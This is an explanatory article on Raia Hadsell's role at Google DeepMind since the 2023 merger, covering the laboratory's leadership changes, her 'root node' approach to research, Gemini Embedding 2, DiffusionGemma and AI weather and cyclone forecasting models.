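# Raia Hadsell on research priorities at Google DeepMind since the 2023 merger

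## Hadsell's role and how Google DeepMind divides its research

Raia Hadsell is a computer scientist and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. Google created the laboratory in April 2023 by merging two of its research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. The laboratory is best known for Gemini, the AI models behind Google's chatbot app and the AI features of its search engine. Hadsell co-leads the Frontier AI unit, whose longer-range research should lead to later products and technologies. In talks since the merger, she has explained how she thinks such a unit should choose its problems and why she thinks it should look beyond language models, the systems behind chatbots.

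Hadsell's first degree, from Reed College in the 1990s, was in religion and philosophy. She then took a doctorate in computer science at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. There she worked on vision for off-road robots and on Siamese networks, which learn to judge whether two inputs, such as two photographs of a face, belong together. Her robotics thesis won an Outstanding Dissertation award in 2009. After posts at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and SRI International, she joined DeepMind in early 2014, when it had between 30 and 50 staff and Google had just bought it. She writes on her website that she went there to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. She spent the following years working on robots, software agents that navigated Paris using only Street View photographs,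 and neural networks that keep old skills while learning new ones.

### The 2023 merger

Before 2023, Google funded two AI research groups with overlapping aims. The Brain team was part of a larger division, Google Research, while DeepMind had its own chief executive in London. Together they had produced a good part of the technology behind current AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" out of fear for its search business (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). It merged the two groups less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

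The two executives who announced the merger talked about speed and did not mention OpenAI. In *Google DeepMind*, an April 2023 post by Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote that one team with Google's computing resources behind it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who became head of the merged laboratory, told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that they needed greater speed, closer collaboration, better execution and simpler decision-making. Competition with OpenAI was very probably a large part of the reason for the merger, but that is an inference from the timing.

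Both men promised that the laboratory would build more capable general AI safely and responsibly. They also promised products, so the merged laboratory had a commercial job as well as a scientific one from its first day. Pichai said Hassabis would lead research that would "help power the next generation of our products and services". Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, became chief scientist of both Google Research and the new laboratory. His first big project, which became Gemini, was a series of multimodal models, meaning models that handle images or sound as well as text.

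Hassabis also announced a Scientific Board to oversee the progress and direction of research. He put it under Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-serving DeepMind researcher who had started the company's deep learning team. Zoubin Ghahramani joined the research leadership and reported to Kavukcuoglu. Neither message names Hadsell.

Google Research continued after the merger and kept algorithms and theory, privacy, quantum computing, health, and climate and sustainability, among other fields. Some of its work has always overlapped with Google DeepMind's. According to the biography for Hadsell's CERN talk, *Frontier of Intelligence*, she leads Google DeepMind teams that work on weather and climate models.

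### The technical terms

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Google DeepMind lists Gemini as its core foundation model series, covering text, images, video, audio and code. Scaling means increasing the training data, the computing power and the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts to improve the output), in the expectation that the model's ability will rise with them. Hadsell wrote in the abstract of her keynote at a machine learning conference in May 2024, which she reproduces on her website, that the field had "yet to hit the ceiling of scaling dividends" and that researchers were asking what would come next.

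Hadsell became known in the field for her work on catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses a skill when it is trained on a new task. This happens because the new training changes the parameters that the old skill depended on. Elastic weight consolidation, a method Hadsell helped devise, estimates how much each parameter matters to the old task. While the network learns the new task, the method penalizes moving parameters away from their old values, and the penalty is heavier for those that matter more, so the unimportant ones can still change freely. Progressive networks, another of her group's methods, leave the old network unchanged and attach a new one that can use what the old one learned.

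Air Street Press' *Announcing Raia Hadsell (Google DeepMind) at RAAIS 2026* credits the 2017 paper on elastic weight consolidation to Hadsell, which slightly overstates her role. The paper had fourteen authors, including Hassabis, with James Kirkpatrick listed first and Hadsell last.

An autoregressive model produces its output one step at a time, and each step depends on the earlier ones. Most language models are autoregressive. They predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one), add it to the text, and predict again from the longer text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The method also works on data other than text. A weather model, for example, can predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next one.

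During training, researchers gradually add noise to pictures or text, and a diffusion model learns to remove it. To generate something new, the model starts from noise and removes it over several steps. This approach is familiar from image and video generators. Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language* (2026) explains that a diffusion model for text drafts a whole block at once and can still revise early words in light of later ones. An ordinary autoregressive model can't revise the words it has already generated.

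### Who runs what

Several people, including Noam Shazeer, Oriol Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, shared the lead on Gemini until the summer of 2026. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*, and Vinyals left in August. By then Kavukcuoglu was the only co-lead still at Google. He had moved to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, within the previous year, and oversight of Gemini moved with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*.

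Google DeepMind has a separate unit for science, AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives, led by Pushmeet Kohli. Google's *Pushmeet Kohli* page lists its fields as biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity. The unit's most famous product is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and earned Hassabis and John Jumper a share of a Nobel prize in 2024. Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli* profile lists many later systems, including AlphaGenome, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve. Kohli is also chief scientist of Google Cloud, which rents out computing power.

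The Frontier AI unit is harder to define by subject. In its 2026 speaker biography of Hadsell, MIT Technology Review says the unit focuses on turning "pioneering ideas into the next generation of products and future technologies", which is close to Pichai's wording of 2023. Hadsell (2026) was more specific in *How Google DeepMind is researching the next Frontier of AI for Gemini*, presented at a conference for AI engineers in London in April. It listed the questions that occupy the unit: which architectures (network designs) Gemini should use next, which problems only AI can address, and how to build the future of intelligence, including human and robotic intelligence. The first question ties the unit to the company's main product, but the other two are broad enough to cover almost any AI research.

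Hadsell told the April audience that she helps run a unit of about 1,200 scientists and engineers in 10 labs. After her talk at a London summit in June, Air Street Press, which belongs to the event's organisers, put the unit at roughly a thousand researchers and engineers on about a hundred projects. Both counts are loose enough to be compatible. They suggest an average of around 120 people per lab and ten per project, though staff may well work on more than one project.

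Hadsell co-leads the unit, according to her website and all her conference biographies, but no public source identifies the other leader. Her title does not make her the head of research at Google DeepMind, where Kohli is also a vice president of research.

Hadsell's talks can give a wrong impression of which research she leads, because she speaks about work from across the laboratory. In a talk in Vienna in October 2024, for example, she presented protein folding alongside hurricane prediction, although protein folding belongs to Kohli's unit. She is also listed as a contributor to Gemini 2.5 and to Gemma 2, a smaller model that Google lets anyone download. These credits show that she or her teams did part of the work, but not that she was in charge of either model.

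The date of her promotion to vice president is also uncertain. In 2022 MIT Technology Review listed her as senior director of research and robotics at DeepMind. The earliest page with the new title is an announcement of her May 2024 keynote, which Google DeepMind (2024) published on 3 May 2024. No source gives the month of the promotion. The merger happened between those two dates, so it is impossible to tell whether the promotion was part of the reorganisation.

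### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google published memos by Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announcing that Hassabis would be chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He kept his job at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, and nobody took the title of chief executive. Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini model development, "Frontier AI research", and the teams responsible for the Gemini app and for outside developers.

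Dean left the same day after 27 years at Google. He and Sanjay Ghemawat, another of Google's most senior engineers, were starting a company to speed up scientific discovery, with Google as an investor. Vinyals and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, went with them, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

Accounts differ on what the change means. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for the big picture, and he had reportedly been handing Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for a year. Three unnamed DeepMind engineers quoted by Nolan saw power moving from London to Mountain View and the laboratory losing some of its independence, though three is a small sample of a large laboratory. A Google spokesperson disputed this and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. DeepMind was nevertheless under pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro had by then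 missed several release dates, and some outsiders, including one quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), linked Google's lag in coding to Hassabis's interest in other research directions.

"Frontier AI research" almost certainly includes Hadsell's unit, so she now works under Kavukcuoglu, who told staff in a memo quoted by Axios that his "primary focus" was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap. Like Hadsell, he studied under LeCun at New York University, and the two wrote several papers together, including the one on progressive networks.

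Nothing public indicates that her own post has changed. The August memos do not mention her. MIT Technology Review listed her as the speaker for *The Industrialization of Intelligence* (2026), a session on 30 September, and her biography on the magazine's events site still describes her as vice president and co-leader of the Frontier AI unit. The biography is weak evidence, since she may have supplied it before August.

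## Choosing deep problems and supplying new methods to Gemini

### Root nodes

Hadsell chooses research problems using an analogy with the tree diagrams of computer science, in which one root branches into many leaves. A root node is a deep unsolved problem, and the leaves are the many applications that solving it makes possible. In her London talk of April 2026, she said that her unit looks for root nodes and is "not gonna waste time on the leaves". It takes a large unsolved area and tries to solve the deepest problem in it. Outside partners help find the root problems and later help apply the solutions. Hadsell added that a problem should also be worth solving, since a deep problem could have a useless or harmful solution.

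Taken literally, the rule excludes much of an AI company's daily work, such as tuning a model for one customer or fixing a known weakness in one product. Gemini can't compete unless somebody does that work, so the whole laboratory couldn't follow the rule. Hadsell's unit can follow it because other teams at Google DeepMind build and ship Gemini.

It is harder to say whether anyone can recognise a root problem before solving it. A problem's depth depends on what people later build on the solution, which nobody can count in advance. Sometimes a field does agree beforehand, as biologists did about predicting protein structures. They had wanted to do it for decades before AlphaFold and knew how they would use the predictions. Hadsell's own career has less obvious cases. Catastrophic forgetting looked like a root problem in 2017, but developers of large language models have mostly worked around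 it with more data and retraining, without protecting individual parameters as her method did. The Siamese networks of her doctorate were an early form of a technique that now underlies search across text, pictures and sound, which would have been difficult to foresee in the 2000s.

Hadsell did not explain how to tell such cases apart early, or give an example of a project that the unit rejected as a leaf. Her remarks about partners are a partial answer, because people who need an application often know what is missing. The laboratory's weather research began this way, when a scientist at the Met Office, the UK's weather agency, asked a question about rainfall. The rule is too loose to rank one project above another, and is probably most useful as a habit of asking what else a solution would make possible.

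One of the jobs she gave the unit, choosing Gemini's next architectures, seems like a root problem because Google builds so many products on Gemini. Two releases she presented in 2026 give some idea of how new methods and Gemini contribute to each other.

### Gemini Embedding 2

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, image or sound, so that similar things get similar lists. A search system can store an embedding for every item in a collection, compute one for the user's query, and return the items whose embeddings are closest to it. Hadsell compared embeddings to what neuroscientists call a Jennifer Aniston cell. A small group of neurons responds to one person, whether the subject reads her name, sees her photograph or hears her voice. Hadsell called embedding models a "critical companion to generative AI", because people sometimes want to find something that already exists.

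Google released Gemini Embedding 2 as a preview in March 2026. It places text, images, video, audio and documents in a single space (Choi and Duerig, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*), so a typed sentence can retrieve a video clip directly. Hadsell misstated some of the input limits in April, giving 128 seconds for video and 80 for audio. Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* page lists 120 seconds for silent video, 80 for video with sound and 180 for audio alone.

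The training method is contrastive, meaning that it pulls related items together and pushes unrelated ones apart. The technical paper, *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) by Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, describes batches of pairs, each with a query and an item that matches it. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each query, training tries to reduce this quantity:

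loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the query's similarity to the right item. The sum runs over its similarities s⁻ to wrong items, which are mostly the answers to other queries in the same batch, and sometimes include one deliberately confusing item. The constant τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to small differences. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is only one wrong item. If s⁺ is 0.5 and s⁻ is 0.4, the fraction in the brackets is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training moves the similarities to 0.7 and 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.993 and the loss falls to 0.007.

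The full embedding has 3,072 numbers, so searching a large collection takes a lot of computation. The team therefore used Matryoshka representation learning, named after Russian nesting dolls. It applies the same loss separately to the first 768 numbers, the first 1,536, and all 3,072. This trains the model to put the most useful information first, so a shortened embedding still works.

Hadsell's example was a search that starts with the first 256 numbers and then expands. Suppose there are a million video clips and the query is "a dog jumping into a lake". On the first 256 numbers, clip A has a similarity of 0.62 to the query, clip B 0.60 and clip C 0.31. The system keeps the best hundred clips, including A and B, and compares those again on all 3,072 numbers. Now A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.71, so B comes first. The first pass needs 256 million multiplications and the second about 300,000,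 which together are roughly a twelfth of the 3 billion needed to compare every clip in full. The risk is that clip C, which the first pass eliminated, might have had the best full score.

That risk is greater with 256 numbers than with the sizes Google recommends. Shanbhogue and colleagues optimised the shortened embeddings for 768 and 1,536 numbers, and Choi and Duerig advise developers to use those sizes or the full 3,072 for the best quality. A first pass on 768 numbers would still cut the computation to about a quarter.

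Hadsell also argued that a single model loses less information than a chain of separate ones, and the paper reports a direct test of this. The team had the model find relevant text passages for spoken queries. On a 100-point measure of how high the right passage ranked, it scored 74.0 from the raw audio and 70.4 when a speech recogniser transcribed the audio first. The gap was 2 points when the query and passage were in the same language and 5 points when they were in different ones. This is good evidence for her claim, at least for speech. The model also beat the multimodal rivals the team tested on most benchmarks, though a Voyage AI model was slightly ahead on retrieving documents, by 65.5 to 64.9.

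The gains on computer code, by contrast, came mostly from synthetic training data that Gemini had helped to generate. On three code-search tasks, Google's previous embedding model averaged 70.5, while the new one averaged 73.0 without the synthetic data and 86.3 with it. The new model's starting parameters also came from Gemini. So in this case the research took more from Gemini than it contributed, and the contrastive loss at its centre was already old.

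The project does fairly well, though, as a root problem that leads to further work and applications. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) applies the same contrastive and nested training to a later Google model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Embedding 2* page quotes an executive at Paramount Skydance who uses the model to search film archives and reports that the right clip comes first for 85.3% of text queries. Google chose the testimonial, so it is weak evidence of quality, but it does show that a partner is using the method. Hadsell credited the model to a group at Google that had worked on embeddings for a long time, and she is not among the paper's contributors.

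### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma is closer to a candidate for a new architecture. Google released it on 10 June 2026 as an experimental model that anyone can download, and Hadsell presented it in London less than 48 hours later. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) lists her as one of ten senior sponsors, along with Hassabis, Dean and Kavukcuoglu. The team retrained Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with about 25 billion parameters, to write by diffusion. This took less than a tenth as many training tokens as the original.

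During the first stage of retraining, the team took blocks of 256 tokens from ordinary text and replaced a random share of them with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The model learned to recover the originals. The finished model writes in six steps:

1. The model processes the prompt from left to right and stores the result.
2. It fills a "canvas" of 256 positions with random tokens.
3. In one pass over the whole canvas, it estimates the probability of every possible token at every position. Each estimate can depend on the positions after it as well as those before.
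4. It keeps the tokens it is most certain of and replaces all the others with fresh random ones. A token that it kept in one pass can still change in the next.
5. It repeats this up to 48 times, but stops early once its best guess has stopped changing and its average uncertainty is very low. The average is about 12 passes.
6. It freezes the block, adds it to the stored text and starts another canvas.

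DiffusionGemma can revise anything in the current block of 256 tokens but nothing in earlier blocks, so it writes a long answer from left to right, block by block, much as autoregressive models do token by token.

DiffusionGemma's speed comes from the way chips handle memory. When an autoregressive model serves one person, the chip spends very little time on arithmetic and most of it fetching parameters from memory, which it has to repeat for every token. A DiffusionGemma pass takes roughly three times as long as a single-token pass but yields about 20 finished tokens on average. At the release, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) reported in *DiffusionGemma* that the model was up to four times faster, generating more than 1,000 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. The August technical report gives a later measurement of 1,479 tokens per second, compared with 303 for Gemma 4, even with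 a small extra model speeding up Gemma 4 by guessing several tokens ahead.

O'Donoghue and Flennerhag said that the output is worse than standard Gemma 4's, and they recommended Gemma 4 for applications that need the best quality. The loss in quality varies a lot by task. The retrained model can still write from left to right, so readers can also use the technical report to separate the effect of retraining from the effect of drafting in blocks. All the scores below are for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

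| Test | DiffusionGemma, in blocks | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

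DiffusionGemma lost 19 points in mathematics, but recovered 15 of them when the same parameters generated text from left to right. On LiveCodeBench it lost only 8 points, and most of that loss remained with left-to-right generation. The team attributes the losses to the short retraining, the choice to optimise for speed, and design decisions inherited from Gemma 4 that may not suit diffusion. These reasons are plausible, but testing them would require a comparable model trained for diffusion from the start.

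#### Sudoku and self-correction

In her June talk, as Air Street Press summarised it, Hadsell said that a left-to-right model is structurally ill-suited to sudoku. The digit in the first empty cell has to agree with digits that come much later in the 81-cell sequence. A model that fills in the grid in order, without working it out beforehand, has to choose the first digit before it reaches the rest. A diffusion model can adjust all the cells together.

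The argument is sound, but the published experiment supports only part of it. DiffusionGemma as released solved about 0% of the sudoku puzzles. After extra training on sudoku, it solved about 80%, according to Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*, and needed about 12 passes, while the released version used all 48. The technical report gives a similar result of 84.4%. So the architecture can learn sudoku, but it showed no advantage without special training. Testing Hadsell's claim requires a comparison with an autoregressive model given the same training, and Google gave no score for one.

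She also showed the model correcting itself, with a wrong answer after the first pass and a consistent, correct block by the third. The technical report has a similar example. The team asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma for 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps, reached −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma's draft also began with −1, but it changed the answer to −15 on the next pass and then settled on the correct answer, −25.

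Autoregressive models can also correct themselves by reasoning at length. Gemma 4 eventually reached the right answer here. Its first answer was wrong only because the prompt required the answer before the working and the team had turned off its reasoning mode. With that mode on, an autoregressive model can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again before it gives any answer. It can't erase the mistake, but the user may not care. On the AIME problems, Gemma 4 scored 88.3 with reasoning and 80.0 without. DiffusionGemma scored 69.1 with reasoning and 50.8 without, so its ability to revise a draft did not replace reasoning at length.

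Diffusion offers a faster way to make some corrections. Across seven benchmarks, Gemma 4 used an average of 7,207 tokens per problem and DiffusionGemma used 4,001. At their measured speeds, that takes Gemma 4 about 24 seconds and DiffusionGemma about 3. For somebody editing code or text on their own computer, the time saved could easily be worth losing a few points of accuracy.

Diffusion is much less useful for Gemini, which runs mainly in data centres. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August, according to Pichai and Hassabis. When a server handles many requests together, it fetches the parameters once for all of them, which leaves no idle arithmetic capacity for diffusion to use. In the team's tests, autoregressive Gemma 4 overtook DiffusionGemma in total output at around 32 simultaneous requests. The team had not yet optimised DiffusionGemma for large batches,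 so that number may change. Still, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag warned that diffusion could make heavily used cloud services more expensive to run.

DiffusionGemma is therefore a real alternative to the usual kind of language model, but it isn't yet a better design for Gemini. It may prove more useful elsewhere. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes a speech recogniser built on it within weeks of its release, and other researchers have used it to draft radiology reports.

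### The dispute over coding

By August 2026 Google was behind in coding, and that month's leadership change started an argument about why. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's models lagged significantly behind rivals on tests of coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. On his company's general index, Google's strongest released model also trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

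Dan Shipper, chief executive of the AI subscription service Every, was the outsider quoted by Axios who linked this lag to Hassabis's research interests. He wrote that Hassabis thought other "fundamental research directions (like world models)" mattered more to his long-term goal, even if they did less for Google's competitiveness at the time. World models, which predict how an environment changes, including in response to actions, are among the subjects Hadsell promotes most.

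Three engineers inside the laboratory agreed with the complaint about coding, though not necessarily with Shipper's explanation. They told Nolan that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because the company had failed to prioritise coding. One said the mistake dated from the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If so, Google neglected coding mainly because of other product goals, rather than exploratory research. This engineer was better placed to know than Shipper, an outsider, but is a single anonymous source. None of the critics gave figures for how many people or how much computing power each kind of work received.

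Google acknowledged the weakness but did not accept the suggested cause. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and agents, and that its teams were focused on this. Pichai wrote to staff that Google was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve". He also presented the reorganisation as a way to speed up the models while continuing to pursue AGI and science, so he did not accept that the laboratory had to choose between them.

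The next large release put coding first. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 30 September 2026) introduced a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense", which Google made generally available on 13 October. By December Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models, along with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind said Argon had scored above the trend on its internal index of capability, and that it credited more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview that The News International published in late November, Kavukcuoglu also named the use of AI to build its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

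None of these explanations mentions a new architecture. That gives the critics some support, since Google improved its position quickly once it put more resources into the problem. But Google hasn't said whether those resources were taken from exploratory research, so it is impossible to tell whether such research had been holding Gemini back. A few months is also a short time to judge root-node work. The DiffusionGemma team, for example, first described its block-by-block writing method in an unpublished manuscript from June 2023, three years before the model came out.

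The critics were talking about Hassabis and the laboratory as a whole, and neither Shipper nor Nolan's engineers mentioned Hadsell. She doesn't appear to have said in public how Google DeepMind should divide its people or computing power between Gemini and longer-range research. Her remark about not wasting time on leaves describes how her own unit picks problems, and it would apply equally whether the unit had 5% or half of the laboratory's computing power.

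## Weather forecasting and the case for models beyond language

### The argument

Hadsell made her fullest case against the field's focus on language in June 2026. According to Air Street Press's paraphrase, she said the most important thing Google DeepMind has learned is that a large model trained on enough data from a complex system learns that system's underlying patterns. Language, weather, biology and physical movement are all such systems, and she considers it a waste that almost all of the field's attention goes to language. The summary quotes her very little, so "waste" may not be her own word.

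The argument depends on four assumptions. There must be enough data about the system. Learning to predict that data must teach a model how the system behaves, and what the model learns must hold in new conditions. A specialised model must also do the job better than a general language model, since otherwise the field could get the same results by continuing to work on language. Hadsell's conclusion depends on this last assumption, but Air Street Press doesn't report her arguing for it.

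Weather is Hadsell's main scientific example, and it is a good test because physics-based models are strong competitors and forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather. In April she called the problem "quite tractable for neural network models", given forty years of global data. She is not an author of the main weather papers, though one of them thanks her for her support.

### GraphCast and GenCast

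Weather agencies normally forecast by solving the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, trained a neural network on past weather instead. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GraphCast represents the atmosphere as about a million grid points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator, with 227 values at each for temperature, wind, humidity and so on at different heights. It forecasts in four steps:

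1. It takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and transfers them from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe.
2. Linked points on the mesh exchange information 16 times. Some links are short and others very long, so information can cross a large region in a few exchanges.
3. It converts the result back into grid values, which are the predicted changes over the next six hours, and adds them to the current weather.
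4. It uses this prediction as its newest input and starts again. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast.

Hadsell said that GraphCast forecasts up to 15 days ahead, but its published horizon is 10.

GraphCast gives a single forecast, which becomes blurry at longer range because training minimised the squared error. Suppose a storm will bring 40-knot winds to one of two islands, each equally likely, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one island has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 3,200 if it is wrong, or 1,600 on average. A forecast of 20 knots on both islands always has an error of 800, so it scores better even though it describes weather that can't happen.

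GenCast, introduced in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), produces many possible forecasts instead. It is a diffusion model that generates a sharp, plausible picture of the weather 12 hours ahead from the two previous states. Thirty of these steps make a 15-day forecast. Different starting noise produces a different forecast, so a set of 50 can show how likely the storm is to hit each island.

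Hadsell said that GenCast was more accurate than the benchmark forecasts 97% of the time. In the published results, it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the leading system of its kind, on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. A target is a combination of variable, height and lead time, such as the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, five days ahead. Each score averages forecasts from across 2019, so GenCast could beat the ensemble on a target and still be less accurate on many individual days. Price and colleagues note that the targets also overlap, because weather variables depend on one another. Hadsell said a forecast takes eight minutes, which is the time needed to generate one possible future on one chip. Generating fifty futures would take nearly seven hours on that chip, or eight minutes on 50 chips.

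### FGN and direct training on cyclones

The next model, the functional generative network (FGN), produces varied forecasts by making small random changes to the network itself. For *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four separate networks. At every six-hour step, 32 random numbers adjust a network's calculations for the whole globe at once, which helps the forecasts for neighbouring places vary together. FGN produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast because it needs only one pass per step instead of dozens.

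FGN learns by minimising the continuous ranked probability score, which grades a set of forecasts for one place and time:

CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ × average |x − x′|

Here x and x′ are forecasts drawn at random from the set, and y is what happened. Suppose half the forecasts give 30 knots and half give 50, and the wind reaches 50. The average error is 10 and the average difference between two forecasts is also 10, so the score is 10 minus half of 10, or 5. If every forecast had given 40 knots, the score would have been 10, which is worse. But if the wind had reached 40, the split set would still have scored 5, while the identical forecasts would have scored a perfect 0. Over many cases, a model scores best when its forecasts differ about as much as the real uncertainty warrants.

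Hadsell described FGN as predicting cyclones directly, which is true only of a later version. The 2025 model predicts general weather, and a separate program then identifies cyclones in the output. This method predicts a storm's position well, but the model's 28-kilometre grid is too coarse to capture peak winds.

Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, solved much of this problem with the WeatherNext Cyclones model. They trained it on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and about 10 megabytes of records on nearly 5,000 cyclones. Before training, they turned the storm records into maps. One map has a peak at each storm's centre, and others show properties such as maximum wind speed in a disc with a 120-kilometre radius around that centre. The network learns to predict these maps together with the weather, and a simple program extracts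 each storm's path and strength from them.

| Model | Training data | Test years | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 2018 | Beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90.3% of 1,380 targets |
| GenCast | ERA5, 1979–2018 | 2019 | Beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets |
| FGN | ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses, up to 2022 | 2023 | Beat GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average |
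| WeatherNext Cyclones | Global analyses and cyclone records, up to the year before each test | 2023–2025 | Five-day track error of 230 km in 2023–24, against 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble |

The weather models are much smaller than DiffusionGemma, which has about 25 billion parameters. GraphCast has 37 million, and each FGN network has 180 million. So the weather results support the part of Hadsell's claim about data much better than the part about large models.

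### The hurricane record

Hadsell cited Hurricane Lee as an example of what GraphCast can do, saying that it predicted the storm's landfall in Nova Scotia nine days ahead, compared with six for the best physics-based models. She placed the storm in late 2024, but it was in September 2023. A single storm is also weak evidence. Across cyclones from 2018 to 2021, Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast predicted tracks significantly better than ECMWF's single forecast only from 18 hours to 4.75 days ahead.

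The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has better evidence because it grades its own forecasts and the models it uses after every season. In 2025 it used AI models in live forecasting for the first time. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that Google DeepMind's cyclone model slightly beat the official track forecasts in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat the official forecasts and every combination of models from 48 to 120 hours ahead.

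The results for intensity were less impressive. In the Atlantic, the model was about as accurate as the official forecasts at most lead times. In the eastern Pacific, it was the best individual model up to 48 hours ahead, but physics-based regional models did better after that.

This was a live test, so nobody could have fitted the model to the results. But one season is a small sample, and the comparison left out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, which formed before the model was available. The forecasters could also use the model's predictions, so the official forecasts were not independent of it. Cangialosi and Martinez are also co-authors of the WeatherNext Cyclones paper.

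The NHC published its 2025 report at the end of March 2026, so its report on 2026 is probably some months away. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives preliminary track errors up to 6 September, which are lower for Google DeepMind's model than for any other public model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. These figures come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who co-wrote the cyclone paper.

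### A record built with physics

ECMWF produced ERA5 by combining past observations with the physics-based model it used for forecasting in 2016. Google DeepMind's models also start every forecast from an analysis of current weather that ECMWF makes in a similar way. The forty years of data therefore exist partly because of decades of work on physics-based forecasting, and other fields may have nothing comparable.

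ERA5 includes repeated corrections from observations, so AI models trained on it can learn more than the physics model's own forecasts contain. Training on ERA5 does make some scores harder to interpret. Lam and colleagues graded GraphCast against ERA5, which it had learned to reproduce, and graded ECMWF's forecasts against ECMWF's own later analyses. The cyclone results are more convincing because they use storm records that experts compile from observations.

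The models also inherit the record's faults. The laboratory's weather work began with a question about rainfall, but the GraphCast, GenCast and FGN teams all left rainfall out of their main scores because they distrusted the available data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), an outside test by researchers at the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, compared FGN with ECMWF's ensemble on 41 cyclones from 2025. FGN forecast the location better for about 90% of them but underestimated peak winds. Its predicted intensities were close to those in ERA5, which are too low, even though its developers had trained it further on better data.

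In 2025, ECMWF's own AI model was also very good at forecasting tracks but showed almost no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark that tested several AI models on storms from 2023, likewise found that realistic intensity forecasts required corrections afterwards or special training. WeatherNext Cyclones improved so much because its developers added the missing information. Such a model learns the patterns in its data, which match the atmosphere's only where the data are good.

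### Weather without precedent

In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet, another AI weather model, could predict cyclones stronger than any it had seen in training. Versions trained without any category 3 to 5 storms couldn't forecast category 5 storms. When the researchers removed those storms from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, the model could still forecast category 5 storms in that ocean because it had learned from storms in the other.

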